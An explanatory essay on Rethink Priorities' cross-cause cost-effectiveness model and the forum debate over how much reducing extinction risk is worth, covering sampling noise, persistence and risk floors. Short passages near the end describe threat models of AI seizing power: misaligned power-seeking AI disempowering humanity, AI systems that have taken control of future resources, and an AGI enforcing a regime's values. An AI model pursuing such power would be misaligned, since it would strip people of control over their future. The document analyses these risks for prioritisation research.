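# Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model and the dispute over the value of reducing existential risk

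## What the model is and how it reaches a result

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM) is a web tool that estimates how much good a charitable project does per $1,000. It covers three areas that donors usually weigh separately: global health and development, farmed animal welfare, and existential risk reduction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism (the movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their resources), released the tool in November 2023. Users can replace its inputs with their own numbers.

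Eight people designed and wrote the software. One of them, Derek Shiller, also wrote the overview that Rethink Priorities (2023) posted on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Norman and Thunberg, in *Webinar invitation*, credit the tool to the organisation's Worldview Investigations Team, which made it for a series of posts called "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation" (the CURVE sequence). Clatterbuck (2024), one of the team's philosophers, wrote in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that the sequence set out to test two popular ideas. The first is that people ought to choose between causes by maximising expected value. The second is that doing so puts existential-risk work above everything else.

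The expected value of an action is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives therefore has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. The argument for existential-risk work relies on this calculation. If a trillion people might live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, which few health charities can match. Clatterbuck reports that this argument is less robust than it looks, because risk work ranges from orders of magnitude better than the alternatives to somewhat worse, depending on a handful of assumptions that are hard to check.

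Arvo Muñoz Morán examined some of those assumptions in a companion report, "How bad would human extinction be?", using his own mathematical model (hereafter the extinction-value model). This model is separate from the CCM and produces a different kind of result.

The CCM compares work on bednets, hen welfare and human survival using a single unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is the loss of one year of healthy life. It reports how many DALYs or their equivalent a project averts per $1,000. The tool's screens used both "extinction risk" and "existential risk", and commenters on the Forum complained that this was confusing. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out in a given period. Existential risk also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a dictatorship that never ends. In a reply under Rethink Priorities' post, Shiller said that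 the model distinguishes extinction from smaller catastrophes but leaves out other outcomes as bad as extinction.

### One calculation, step by step

The tool's templates include an "AI Misalignment Megaproject", a programme costing at least $8 billion to keep advanced AI systems from pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

The user first enters the project's cost, the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much it lowers the yearly risk, how long the effect lasts, and the risk of extinction in each coming period. For uncertain quantities, the user enters a range instead of a single number and chooses the shape and bounds of the distribution. The tool uses default values for any inputs the user doesn't change.

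The software then draws 150,000 independent samples from each distribution. Each set of draws makes up one run, which represents one way things could go. This approach, called the Monte Carlo method, simulates the situation many times and averages the results instead of solving for the average with algebra.

The model picks the project's outcome at random in each run. Mo Putera pointed out in the comments under Rethink Priorities' post that the default settings gave the megaproject a 2.7% chance of having any effect, and a 70% chance that an effect, if it occurred, would be good. Out of 150,000 runs, the project therefore does nothing in about 145,950, lowers the risk in about 2,835, and backfires by raising the risk in about 1,215.

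Most of the 4,050 runs in which the risk changes still score zero, because a lower risk saves nobody if humanity would have survived those decades anyway or if the disaster happens despite the project. Only runs in which the project prevents or causes the disaster (decisive runs) get a nonzero score.

When a project averts or causes extinction in a run, the model estimates the value of humanity's survival. It divides the future into eras, each with a fixed yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is r, humanity survives n years with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so a yearly risk of 0.1% leaves a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. The project changes the risk for a few decades at most. The model follows humanity through the eras until extinction or a cutoff, by default a thousand years away, and adds up the years of human life. These years count as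 a gain if the project averted extinction and as a loss if it caused it. The model also counts life-years lost in smaller catastrophes. Finally, it compares the life-years with the project's cost and averages over all 150,000 runs, including runs with a value of zero.

When the cutoff is far in the future, the model also includes the settlement of other star systems. It assumes that people spread outward at the same constant speed v in every direction, so the settled sphere has a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³ after t years. Multiplying that volume by the number of habitable systems per unit of volume and the population of each system gives the number of people alive. Total life-years over the whole period are then proportional to v³T⁴, where T is the time from the start of the expansion to extinction. Doubling the speed multiplies life-years by eight and doubling the survival time multiplies them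 by sixteen, while doubling the value of each life only doubles the total value. This is why Rethink Priorities found that speed of expansion and time until extinction matter more than anything else in the calculation.

In each run, the model determines at random whether a project succeeds, so a project with a 30% chance of failing scores zero in about 30% of runs. Reducing its value by 30% in every run would give the same average, but the team chose to simulate failures because this shows how likely the money is to be wasted, which matters to donors who dislike risk. This method has a drawback for projects that almost never succeed.

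The CCM treats health and animal projects more simply. For global health, it takes estimates from outside sources such as GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and puts a probability distribution around each one. For farmed animals, it combines the size of the population, the share a campaign reaches, the improvement in welfare and the cost. It then discounts the result for the chance that the species is not sentient and for its capacity for welfare, using default values from Rethink Priorities' own Moral Weight Project. Another module values research projects by the money that a discovery would shift to more effective uses.

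### What the team found

Over a long horizon, and with inputs the team found plausible, existential-risk projects have a higher expected value than all other projects. If the user allows for the possibility of fast expansion, the expected value of these projects becomes enormous, almost no matter how unlikely that possibility is.

The most promising animal projects came out far ahead of the best global health projects, with somewhat more uncertainty. One commenter listed the default results as 714 DALYs per $1,000 for a campaign to get hens out of cages, 39 for a good global health project, and 21 for GiveWell's grant bar. Shiller warned in the comments on Rethink Priorities' post that the health figures are accurate only to within about an order of magnitude. The gap of 18 to 34 times is wider than that, but it also depends on how much weight a hen's suffering gets. The overview listed expected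 and surprising findings together, and a reader who thought this one was meant as a surprise objected that older estimates from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, already supported the same conclusion. Shiller agreed that the result was not particularly surprising given the team's own moral weights.

Even for fairly ordinary projects, a surprisingly large share of the expected value came from the few runs in which several inputs were at the far ends of their ranges at once. Some of these results were too extreme to fit on the tool's charts.

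### Why the average for risk work can change sign

When the model included the possibility of a long future, the average result for a project to reduce existential risk swung between positive and negative from one batch of 150,000 runs to the next, even with identical inputs. The team says the average stabilizes only after billions of runs.

Vasco Grilo, a commenter who builds such models too, asked whether the CCM was dividing by quantities that could be zero, the only cause of such swings that Grilo had met. Shiller put it down to the cubic growth of the population instead. A 1% difference in the rate of growth, Shiller wrote, can lead to huge differences over 50,000 years, so a single extreme run can settle the sign for the whole batch. If a project backfires in a quarter of cases, perhaps a quarter of batches will have a negative average. (On the plainest reading, settling space 1% faster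 gives about 3% more people at any date, which is a vast number but not a vast proportion. Most of the variation presumably comes from how wide the ranges are.)

Another commenter, Dan_Keys, completed the explanation by pointing out how few runs affect the result. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. A batch of 150,000 runs will then contain, on average, 1.5 runs in which the project averts extinction. The number follows a Poisson distribution very closely, so about 22% of batches contain none (e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22), a third contain exactly one and a quarter contain two. The software therefore typically multiplies all but one or two of its 150,000 values for the speed of expansion by zero.

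If the 1 in 100,000 instead covers decisive runs of both kinds, a quarter of them are backfires in which the project causes extinction, and the largest decisive run always sets the sign, then about 58% of batches come out positive, 19% negative and 22% exactly zero. A single backfire can make a batch's average negative. For example, the project might avert extinction twice in a batch, saving a trillion life-years each time, and cause it once, in a run where humanity would have expanded ten times as fast and so had a thousand times as many people. That backfire loses a thousand trillion life-years. The batch then averages about minus 6.7 billion life-years per run, even though the project is three times as likely to avert extinction as to cause it.

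Keys also proposed a remedy, which is to split the calculation in two. One part works out the chance that the project succeeds or backfires, either exactly or with simulations of its own. The other part spends all 150,000 runs on the value of avoiding extinction. In the simplest case the two combine as

expected gain = (chance of success − chance of backfire) × average value of survival.

With the numbers above, the first factor is five in a million. The result is positive whenever success is more likely than backfire, so its sign no longer depends on luck. The remedy removes only part of the noise, because the size of the result would still depend on rare draws of high speed and long survival.

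Grilo thought this made sense. Nobody from the team answered Keys in the thread, but they did answer someone who asked why they needed simulation at all. They wrote that simulation is flexible, whereas a direct solution "will work until it doesn't, and then it won't work at all". They expected a direct solution to have trouble with the successive eras of risk and with the line between catastrophe and extinction, but said they were adding more direct methods where they could. Michael Dickens, who had worked on the CCM as a contractor, said that good numerical integration is hard to write and the team had no capacity for it. He later wrote some in his spare time but had not tried to run the CCM on it, because so much of the code assumes samples. These are fair reasons not to replace the whole simulation, but they are weaker objections to Keys's idea, which keeps the simulation for the difficult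 part and removes only the long odds.

The team immediately responded by promising an update within days that would let users raise the number of runs into the billions. At Keys's odds, a billion runs would contain about 10,000 decisive ones, so no single backfire would normally determine whether the result was positive or negative. The team also promised to publish the source code, and Rethink Priorities' post now links to a code repository.

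In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a new model to divide donations across causes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes another way of handling extreme runs. Some of the new model's "worldviews", which are bundles of moral and empirical assumptions, give less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile. This weighting reflects a decision about how far to trust long shots and does not reduce sampling noise. The organisation calls the threshold a judgment call. Its effect on Keys's example would be drastic, because the top 2.5% of 150,000 runs is 3,750 runs, which would include every run in which the project averts extinction.

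### Limits that the team admits

The CCM draws each input without regard to the others. In reality some of them probably move together, and Rethink Priorities gives an example that could overturn the main result. If risk projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would colonise space fastest, their expected value might be massively negative. To see why, let s be +1 when a project averts extinction, −1 when it causes it and 0 otherwise, and let V be the value of survival. The expected gain is then

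E[sV] = E[s] × E[V] + Cov(s, V).

Independent draws make the covariance term zero, which also allows Keys's shortcut. If backfires cluster in the futures with the highest V, the term is negative and, because V is so large, can outweigh everything else even when successes outnumber backfires three to one. The team knows of no particular correlation that has this effect, but says the possibility alone is reason to hesitate before accepting the model's rankings.

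EdoArad, another commenter, noted that the software draws shared inputs separately for each project, so two projects that depend on the same fact about the world may get different values for it. As a result, the model probably understates how confident one can be that one project is more cost-effective than another.

To describe an unknown with a distribution, the user has to choose where its range ends, and there is little evidence to guide that choice for a question like the speed of interstellar settlement. The team concedes that the resulting distribution may be somewhat arbitrary and may give a false impression that the ignorance has been dealt with. The finding about rare runs makes this problem worse, because the ends of the ranges, where the guesswork is greatest, account for much of the value.

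The CCM also does not account for the possibility that its structure is wrong. It may lack an important input or connect its inputs incorrectly. If the team has overlooked something that lowers the value of the future, the results are too optimistic. Even without such a bias, the spread of results is narrower than it should be. Drawing billions of samples does not fix either problem, because every run uses the same equations.

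## Persistence: how long a reduction in risk lasts

Muñoz Morán built on a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord introduced and that Adamczewski and another philosopher, David Thorstad, developed. The model counts time in centuries. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. Each century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

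v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it brings the century itself, worth v, plus the future that follows, worth v(1 − r)/r, and the two add up to v/r. So the project gains

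fr × v/r = fv.

The size of the risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk of extinction is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk is ten times as likely to avert extinction, but survival is then worth only a tenth as much, because a humanity that faces a 20% risk every century will probably die out before long anyway.

Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* points out that the gain cannot exceed v, even if the project removes this century's risk entirely. A higher estimate of the risk lowers a project's value even more if projects remove a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fraction of the risk. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

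An obvious response is that good projects might protect more than one century. Thorstad worked this out too. Removing all risk for N centuries gains only N centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever gains f/(1 − f) × v/r, so at 20% risk a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. The one-century result and the permanent result are the two ends of a single formula. If the cut lasts P periods,

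gain = f/(1 − f) × v/r × [1 − (1 − (1 − f)r)ᴾ].

The bracketed term is the chance that humanity dies out within those P periods despite the project. With P = 1 the formula reduces to fv, and as P grows the bracketed term approaches 1.

### The survival-weighted formula

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the full version of his report, switched from centuries to years and let risk and value follow any path. If rₜ is the risk in year t and vₜ the value of that year, the expected value of a world that lasts at most T years is

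E(w) = Σ (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₜ) × vₜ, summed from t = 1 to T.

Each year's value is weighted by the probability that humanity survives to that year. A project's value is E(w) calculated with the lower risks minus E(w) calculated with the original ones.

In his worked example, the yearly risk is 0.22% for a hundred years and 0.01% afterwards, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and every year is worth 1. (Both versions of the report describe 0.22% as a one-in-five chance of surviving the century. It is a one-in-five chance of extinction, since 0.9978¹⁰⁰ is about 0.8, and a footnote in each has it right.) Without the project the future is worth 5,116.5 years. A project that halves the risk for five years raises this to 5,145.2, a gain of 28.6. Changing only the persistence gives these results:

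| Years for which the risk is halved | Gain, in years of present value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 28.6 |
| 50 | 292 |
| 100 | 599 |
| 500 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 1,962 |

Muñoz Morán defines a year of present value as about 8 billion people living for a year at 85% of full health, so the 28.6 years gained by halving the risk of human extinction equal about 194 billion healthy years of life. But halving the risk is a wild assumption. He thinks a relative cut of 0.01% (not 0.01 percentage points) is more realistic. Over five years, that cut gains about two days of present value, or 39 million healthy years.

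During the dangerous century, each extra year of protection adds about six years of value. Over the following four centuries, each extra year adds less than a third of a year, because there is so little risk left to halve. This qualifies Muñoz Morán's conclusion that persistence has diminishing returns, and that an extra year therefore helps short-lived projects most. He drew it from a case in which the risk stays at about 0.22% forever. Humanity then lasts some 450 years on average, so for most of a project that provides 2,000 years of protection, humanity is probably already gone. In his results for a world that becomes safe after a dangerous period, fifty years of protection are worth almost exactly fifty times as much as one, so returns hardly diminish until the danger is over.

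### Why fifty years?

Muñoz Morán let persistence run from one year to for ever, but he doubts the long end of that range. His hypothesis is that it rarely exceeds 50 years. Some projects might cut risk a lot for a short time, and others a little for a long time, but he expects very few to do both. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last until the next election. A shield in space against asteroids could work for thousands of years, but asteroids are a small part of the danger. (Ord puts all natural extinction risks together at about one in 10,000 over the next century, against one in six for existential risk as a whole.)

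His reasons for the limit are that political and technological change wears effects down and that somebody else will probably do something similar eventually. In a footnote to the version Rethink Priorities posted on the Forum, he imagines a project that lowers risk for ten years from year 1, when another group would otherwise have done the same thing in year 5. He asks how long the project's effect lasts but doesn't answer.

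In the worked example, halving the risk for ten years gains 57 years of value if no one else acts. If the other group still acts in year 5, and the overlap lowers the risk no further, protection covers years 1 to 14 instead of years 5 to 14, and the four extra years are worth about 23 years of value. If the other group never acts because the work has already been done, protection covers years 1 to 10 instead of years 5 to 14. The chance of surviving the century doesn't change, and the gain shrinks to about 16 days. So the second reason can reduce a project's value far more than the first, even when the project's effects haven't eroded.

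The 50-year cap on persistence is a guess, though a reasonable one. Muñoz Morán calls it an empirical hypothesis, but he doesn't document how long past efforts lasted, and he says the subject probably deserves its own report. He also seems to have misstated the resulting range of values. According to the report, with persistence capped at 50 years, a 0.01% cut in risk is worth between a ten-thousandth of a year and two billion years of present value, depending on how risk and value develop. But the highest value in the report's table is 546,000 years for a persistence of 50 years, and about two million even for 2,000 years. Values in the billions appear only if the project roughly halves the risk.

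The CCM's limit of a few decades is similar. Rethink Priorities wrote that risk work has "no perpetual impact" on the danger, so its main value lies in getting humanity safely through the present period. A temporary project can still have a permanent result, because people who would have died out survive and have descendants. Much of the later argument concerns the difference between permanently lowering the risk and surviving it in the long term.

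Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* argues that reducing existential risk has great value only if the reduction is fairly persistent, which may be implausible. The critics who discussed this disagreed about whether anything people do now could have lasting effects.

### Could one project make humanity safe for good?

Arepo, a commenter under Rethink Priorities' post, named benign AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets as two big exceptions to the 50-year rule, and concentrated on the settlements. If a catastrophe on one planet is at least partly independent of catastrophes elsewhere, each new planet multiplies the risk of total extinction by some factor below one. Arepo's formula is a(1 − b)ᵖ⁻¹, where a is the risk for a civilisation on one planet, p is the number of planets and b, at most a half, measures how independent they are. With a at 20% and b at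 a half, three planets bring the risk down to 5%. If each planet had a fully independent 20% risk, the chance of losing all three in the same period would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is lower than Arepo's formula allows.

Whether the planets are independent matters much more than the choice of formula. Thorstad accepts that settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the pessimists he answers worry mostly about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, which could also reach Mars. He grants that distance might give a civilisation spread over many light years some warning, but such a civilisation is millennia away. Arepo's estimate explicitly excludes unstoppable AI and weapons that could destroy everything at once, so the two disagree more about which dangers to count than about space settlement.

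Muñoz Morán replied that benign AI and interstellar travel might greatly reduce risk for a long time, but that any single intervention is unlikely to bring them much closer. This is a better answer to the claim that many projects have lasting effects than to the claim that a few projects have a small chance of one. In his worked example, ending all extinction risk today would gain about 4,880 years of value, so a project with a 1.2-in-a-million chance of doing that would be worth as much as one that certainly cuts risk by 0.01% for five years. Calling a lasting effect "unlikely" therefore settles little without an estimate of whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and neither he nor the person he was answering gave one.

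### Events that fix an outcome

In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series, Jack Malde (JKM 2023) argues that to avoid this problem, a project's effects must persist and be contingent, meaning that nobody else would have brought them about. Extinction is permanent, but a humanity that avoids it this year can still die out next year, so Malde thinks it is hard to have a lasting effect by preventing extinction.

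He suggested looking for events that lock in one lasting state of the world rather than another. If the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do nearly everything people can) gains enough power to fix the world's values, it matters for a very long time whether that country is a democracy or a totalitarian state. Artificial sentience might be a similar case. If conscious machines multiply quickly once they exist, their initial level of welfare could last, and campaigning for their moral status beforehand might raise it. Because such an event happens only once, there is no worry that someone else would have done the same thing later.

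Malde admitted that all this was very speculative and might rest on assumptions as contentious as those the series had criticised. He also objected to his own proposal that a better lock-in may be partly in vain if humanity eventually goes extinct anyway. The survival-weighted formula answers most of this objection. An event that makes every future year 1% better adds 1% to E(w). In Muñoz Morán's example, that is a gain of 51 years, more than the gain from halving extinction risk for five years. Extinction would limit how long the improvement lasts, but the 51-year figure already allows for this because the formula discounts every year by the chance that humanity won't reach it.

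In his reply to Malde, Muñoz Morán didn't dispute the examples, and he listed the search for persistent and contingent projects as one promising way forward. Neither of Rethink Priorities' models covers the examples, however. The extinction-value model could include a change in the value of future years, but Muñoz Morán set such projects aside for separate analysis. The CCM has no outcome in which humanity survives under a permanently worse regime.

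Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) details the mechanisms that Malde only alluded to. It answers the common objection that the effects of anything done today will fade over long enough periods. Values have changed throughout history partly because rulers die, their successors think differently and institutions drift. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, keep copies in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors hadn't strayed. Digital minds need not age, and people who design the next generation can choose its values. On this view, past changes in values are poor evidence that values will keep changing.

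The essay also argues that extinction is not a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, it estimates a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If the replacements did as well as humans would have, the value of preventing extinction might fall by about 75%. These numbers are guesses, and Forethought isn't confident that the lock-in events will happen, but if such events are even fairly likely, the 50-year rule misses a large effect.

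### Do effects on the far future fade to nothing?

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Vasco Grilo (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that a project that makes extinction less likely this decade would hardly change the chance of a vast future. The project must make some other futures more likely, but Grilo expects these to be mostly futures only slightly better than extinction, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. Grilo therefore rejects the common practice of multiplying a small cut in extinction risk by the enormous expected value of the future, which gives about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar with the inputs Grilo collected.

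Grilo's evidence is that when people can measure a project's effects, as with health programmes, those effects seem to fade within decades or at most a few centuries. Grilo also likes the CCM's default cutoff of a thousand years, but Rethink Priorities chose it because the distant future is so uncertain, so it gives the argument little support.

Under the survival-weighted formula, a lower risk this year raises the chance of reaching every later year by the same percentage, whether that year is 2030 or 12,000. Grilo's view that the effect fades therefore requires the risk in some later year to rise and cancel it. The commenter tobycrisford asked Grilo whether preventing extinction in 2025 would then make extinction in 2026 or 2027 more likely, even given that humanity had survived until then. Grilo answered that it would, because postponing extinction by a year is much easier than securing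 an enormous future, and not because humanity would get worse at handling danger.

Some averted extinctions must be mere delays. A project that stops one reckless laboratory from releasing a dangerous AI may gain only a few months if another laboratory is close behind. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued with Grilo at length, accepted that many averted extinctions would be delays, but called it "a wild assumption" that all of them would be. If nine out of ten are delays, a project to avert extinction loses nine-tenths of its value. That is a serious loss, but far too small to make the far future negligible, as Grilo's argument requires. Grilo's own estimate of the expected future is 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, so even if only one averted extinction in a billion led to a future of that size, each would still be worth about 10⁴³ lives on average. To make the far future negligible, Grilo assumed for illustration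 that a project's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially with the value of that future. A few decades of data on health programmes cannot establish such a steep decline.

Cotton-Barratt offered childbirth as a counterexample, since birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet medical care during it can add decades. Grilo replied that the numbers for humanity are far more extreme. Another commenter, Larks, imagined saving someone from a bullet that would pass through them in a thousandth of a second, which would give them another fifty years. Grilo answered that a person about to be shot has a life expectancy of a thousandth of a second. But that is their life expectancy before the rescue, and the question is how much the rescue adds. A better objection to Larks is that humanity may be standing in front of a machine gun, in which case stopping one bullet achieves little.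 Tobycrisford ended up close to this position, agreeing with Grilo's headline because the future may not be astronomically valuable. Whether it is depends on how risk develops after the present danger.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had read a draft of the argument and objected on different grounds, in an exchange that began with criticism of the CCM. Greenblatt argued that most existential risk concerns who will control the resources of the distant future (people, a dictator, or AI systems that have taken power) and has little to do with whether anyone survives to use them. Greenblatt guessed that the chance of nobody being in a position to use those resources was about 0.1%, about 300 times lower than the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind. If that is roughly right, both of Rethink Priorities' models leave out most of the problem, as does an argument about whether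 extinction comes a year sooner or later.

Grilo thought a global dictatorship this century quite possible but expected it to pass. Greenblatt guessed that such a regime had about a 5% chance of being permanent, and Grilo guessed about one in a million. Greenblatt defined permanence as controlling more than 80% of the resources of Earth's civilisation for over ten billion years. Neither had data, and historical dictatorships are weak evidence about a regime whose rulers need not die. Grilo added that the probability hardly mattered, because nobody can tell which form of government would be better that far ahead. This doubt about prediction applies to more than dictatorships. As Forethought points out, anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run has already judged that one lasting civilisation would be worse than another.

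## Risk trajectory: whether the danger passes

Averting extinction is worth far more if humanity then survives for a long time than if it soon goes extinct anyway. Muñoz Morán therefore ran the extinction-value model with four risk trajectories, which are possible paths of the yearly extinction risk over time.

In the simplest, the risk stays at about 0.22% a year for ever. In the time of perils, it stays there for a century and then drops to a long-run risk floor of 0.01% a year, as in the worked example above. The third trajectory has several dangerous periods with quiet ones between them. Muñoz Morán calls the dangerous periods great filters, a term he takes from the economist Robin Hanson for the hurdles that a civilisation must clear if it is to last. Advanced AI might be the first, and the death of the sun or a meeting with hostile aliens a later one. His two-filter illustration has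 a century of danger, 500 quiet years, a second dangerous century and then quiet for good. In the fourth trajectory humanity keeps getting better at surviving, and the risk in year t is

r(t) = r₀e^(−λt) + r∞,

where r₀ sets the starting level, λ the speed of the decline and r∞ the floor.

The table shows what a project gains by cutting the risk by 0.01% for five years when every year of survival has the same value. (These results run to 120,000 years, so the figure for the time of perils is higher than the two days given earlier, which stopped at 10,000.)

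| Risk trajectory | Gain, in days of present value |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.18 |
| Time of perils | 3.2 |
| Two great filters | 2.7 |
| Decaying | 0.19 |

The project is worth about 18 times as much if the danger passes as if it stays. Decay in the risk makes hardly any difference to the project's value, presumably because the default rate of decay is so slow that humanity usually dies out before the risk gets low.

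A second filter lowers a project's value surprisingly little. Muñoz Morán puts the loss at about 25%, but his own results show only 18% or 19% for projects that last up to 500 years. A loss of that size is expected if the second filter, like the first, has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because nearly all the value comes after it. For a project that lasts 2,000 years, a second filter raises the value by more than a fifth, since the project is still reducing risk when the filter arrives. Many more filters would make a much larger difference, because humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty more at the same odds.

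### Why the totals stay finite

If humanity could last for ever, the expected value of the future might be infinite, and comparing projects would be pointless. Muñoz Morán proved that this does not happen in his scenarios. Each year contributes its value multiplied by the chance that humanity survives to see it, so he looked at the ratio of one year's contribution to the previous year's:

(vₜ₊₁ / vₜ) × (1 − rₜ₊₁).

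If this ratio settles below 1, the total is finite. The second factor, the chance of surviving each year, stays below 1 by a fixed margin if the annual risk never falls below some positive level. The first factor, the growth in value, settles at 1 as long as value grows no faster than some power of time. If value grows with the cube of time, for example, the factor is (1 + 1/t)³, which is very close to 1 after a few thousand years. The chance of having survived still shrinks by at least a fixed percentage every year, so it eventually falls faster than value grows.

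The proof fails in two cases that he names. The first is uncapped exponential growth in value, where growth of just over 0.01% a year is enough to outweigh a risk floor of 0.01%. He thinks a cap is likely, because even an expanding civilisation can reach only a limited amount of matter. The second is a risk that falls exponentially to zero, which gives humanity some chance of lasting forever and leaves the sum without a limit. A commenter under Rethink Priorities' shorter version of the report guessed that most people who work on existential risk believe in a time of perils followed by a risk that decays to zero. Muñoz Morán agreed that this would make the value infinite again, but pointed out that the universe itself may end.

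The finite totals therefore depend on the floor, and Muñoz Morán writes that he set it at 0.01% "for no particular reason".

### The long-run risk floor

A commenter whom Muñoz Morán addresses as Dan made the most damaging objection to that number. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving a million years is 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 10⁻⁴³, so the model practically rules out a long-lived technological civilisation from the start. Dan also considered a civilisation that has come through its dangerous period and lasted another two million years. It would seem to have a decent chance of reaching three million, but under the model that chance is again about 10⁻⁴³.

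The same arithmetic can support the opposite side. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examined the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom's figure assumes that people could live on Earth for another billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's figure at 15% to 20%, so this seemingly tiny cut would require the risk per century to fall about 100,000-fold. Thorstad concludes that a long future is a lot to assume, while Dan concludes that a constant floor is a poor model. They disagree about how likely a very low risk is.

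The worked example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the universe has no time limit. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of getting through the dangerous century by about 0.45 percentage points, and a humanity that gets through can expect to last 1 divided by the floor. The gain is therefore roughly 0.0045 divided by the floor:

| Long-run risk floor, per year | Gain, in years of present value |
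|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 45 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,480 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 448,000 |

The project is the same in every row. The last row matches a guess by the researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the same thread, that the long-run risk is about one in a million per century. A large gain also requires the danger to pass soon. If it lasted a thousand years instead of a hundred, the chance of surviving it would fall from 80% to 11%, and the gain in the first row would drop from 45 years to about 8.

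Muñoz Morán conceded much of this. He agreed that the risk is unlikely to stay the same for long periods and that a tiny floor might be more realistic, although he had no strong intuitions and thought the risk could also rise. He suggested that one could model Dan's civilisation with great filters and a floor orders of magnitude lower. He defended the default by noting that it gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each century. That is generous for a single century, but Dan's objection concerns survival over ten thousand consecutive centuries.

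A commenter on Thorstad's Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* gave another reason to doubt a constant floor. They argued that 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰, so it would be strange for the risk to stay constant as the population grows.

### Learning from survival

Expected risk can fall even if the true danger never changes. A comment in Dan's thread proposed treating the risk per century as constant but unknown, so that each century survived counts as evidence that it is low. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the chance of surviving n centuries is the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all values of r:

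∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1).

The expected risk is then 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/4 in the third if it survives both. (This is Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating a chance from past results.) The risk falls because high-risk worlds die out early, so survivors probably live in a low-risk one. In Dan's two cases, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10,000, but a civilisation that has already lasted two million years has a two-in-three chance of reaching three million.

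The even spread is, by the comment's own account, only a mathematical convenience, and few people believe in a 50% risk this century. The repair also makes the expected value of the future infinite, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

A project that reduces risk can have finite value even when the future as a whole has infinite expected value. The size of a constant risk cancels out, as before, so halving this century's risk is still worth half a century. The gain becomes infinite if today's danger is separate from the long-run risk and only the long-run risk is uncertain in this way. That could happen in the version Dan suggested, a time of perils with a falling floor of risk beneath it. Another commenter argued more generally that if the floor could be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected value can be infinite even though the actual future is certain to be finite,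 and that only extreme confidence could exclude every such possibility.

In his reply to Dan, Muñoz Morán treated infinite value as separate from the choice of defaults. He welcomed a time-of-perils scenario with decaying risk as more realistic and hoped that he or others would work out what it implies for the value of projects.

### Could AI end the danger?

Whether the risk will fall so far is an empirical question. A common answer among people who worry about AI seems to be that misaligned AI is the main danger now, and that aligned AI, if people manage to build it, will remove that danger and all the others. In *Charting the precipice* (2023), David Rhys Bernard, who belongs to the same team as Muñoz Morán, identified four claims in this argument and divided them into 18 premises.

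| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | (1) Advanced AI that plans and acts strategically becomes feasible. (2) There are strong incentives to deploy it. (3) Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. (4) Someone deploys misaligned AI that seeks power. (5) Some such AI permanently disempowers humanity. (6) Other risks are significant but do not kill everyone first. |
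| Aligned AI brings the risk down for good | (7) It can solve the other existential risks. (8) It also stops misaligned AI. (9) It stays aligned indefinitely. (10) No bad actor ever controls it. (11) No unknown dangers remain. |
| The future is then long, large and good | (12) Aligned AI produces a lot of value. (13) Human lives are good. (14) Animal lives are not too bad. (15) Digital minds matter, and their lives are not too bad. (16) Humanity meets no aliens. |
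| Morality gives that future overwhelming weight | (17) Value adds up across lives. (18) Future lives lose little or no weight for being in the future. |

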